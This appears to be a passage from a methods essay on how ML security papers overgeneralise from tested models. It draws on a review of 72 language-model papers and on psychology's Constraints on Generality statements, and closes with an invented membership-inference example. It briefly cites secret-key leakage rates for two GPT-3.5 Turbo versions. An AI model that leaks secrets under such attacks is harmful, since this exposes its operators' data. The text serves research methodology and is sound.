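### Generalising from stand-in models

Many security papers draw conclusions about models they didn't test. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that 34 of the papers (47%) applied, or probably applied, findings from particular models to others without enough evidence. The problem was present throughout 14 papers, in parts of another 19, and probably in one more. Only five of the 34 discussed it.

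Two reviewers assessed each paper independently before discussing their differences. Their agreement averaged 0.55 across the nine problems they looked for, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About half of the papers used language models as tools, for example to find software bugs, so the 47% isn't a rate for attack papers alone.

An even more common problem was that readers couldn't tell exactly which model the researchers had used. This affected 53 papers throughout and nine in part, and none acknowledged it. In the secret-key experiment, one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. An attack paper should therefore give the exact version of each model and, for downloaded models, the level of compression.

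Evertz and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the tested models unless the sample is diverse and representative. If researchers followed this advice literally, most papers would be of no use to owners of other models. Researchers can be more useful by saying which other models they expect their results to apply to, and why.

### Constraints on generality

In psychology, *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every empirical paper report its limits in a statement that identifies and justifies the target population. The statement should cover the participants, materials, procedures and historical context, and explain which features another researcher must preserve to repeat the study. Authors should list limits that are known or that experts might reasonably suspect, but they needn't guess at every possible one.

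Simons and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which many students came to "remember" a childhood prank that had never happened, especially if they had seen an old class photograph. They expect such photographs to increase false memories of similar events, but warn that the rates may differ in other studies. Similarly, in attack papers, a method's lead over its rivals may carry over to other models better than its score.

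*Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) adds that researchers often can't agree after the fact whether a new study was close enough to the original to count as a direct replication. If a published attack fails on a public transformer, the researchers who published it might object that they meant it only for convolutional networks. Stating in the original paper which models the attack should work on would settle this in advance.

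One objection is that authors may state the limits and then ignore them. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that 335 medical articles, or 62.9% of those reviewed, mentioned limits to generalisability. Of these, 52.2% still made claims that went beyond the population studied. The figures imply that about 56% of the other articles did the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the 335 articles may have mentioned limits only vaguely, so the result doesn't show that naming a specific population would be equally ineffective. But it suggests that editors should check the title and abstract against the stated limits.

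Authors also have an incentive to claim as much as they can, because broad findings are easier to publish. Simons and colleagues therefore want journals to require the statement from everyone, so that cautious authors aren't at a disadvantage.

The standard closing sentence suggested for a constraints on generality section can also mislead. In it, authors declare that they have no reason to believe the results depend on anything else, and readers may take this as evidence of generality even if nobody has looked for other influences. Attack papers could instead list the properties that varied among their models and those that stayed the same. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Guidelines and Examples for Writing an Effective Constraints on Generality Section* also advises authors to discuss how results might vary with the characteristics of the sample, and to allow for limits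 that later research may find.

A statement for an invented paper on membership inference might read:

> We expect our results to hold for convolutional image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and published between 2020 and 2026. We drew 24 such checkpoints at random from a list of those with known training data, with at most one per developer. The attack's average AUC was 0.61, and we predict an AUC between 0.50 and 0.72 for another such checkpoint. Our models varied in size, accuracy and overfitting, but none was pretrained or adversarially trained. The attacker knows the target's architecture and can train 64 shadow models on similar data. We expect lower AUCs for attackers with fewer resources and for pretrained targets, and higher AUCs for models fine-tuned on a few images per class, but we tested none of these cases. We have no evidence about transformers or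 language models. A direct replication should use checkpoints from the same population, 64 shadow models, and equal numbers of members and non-members.

The owner of a pretrained transformer could tell from this statement that the predicted range doesn't apply to their model. The owner of an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet with undisclosed training data would have more reason to rely on the range, but would still have to consider whether poorly documented models are more vulnerable than the 24 in the sample.
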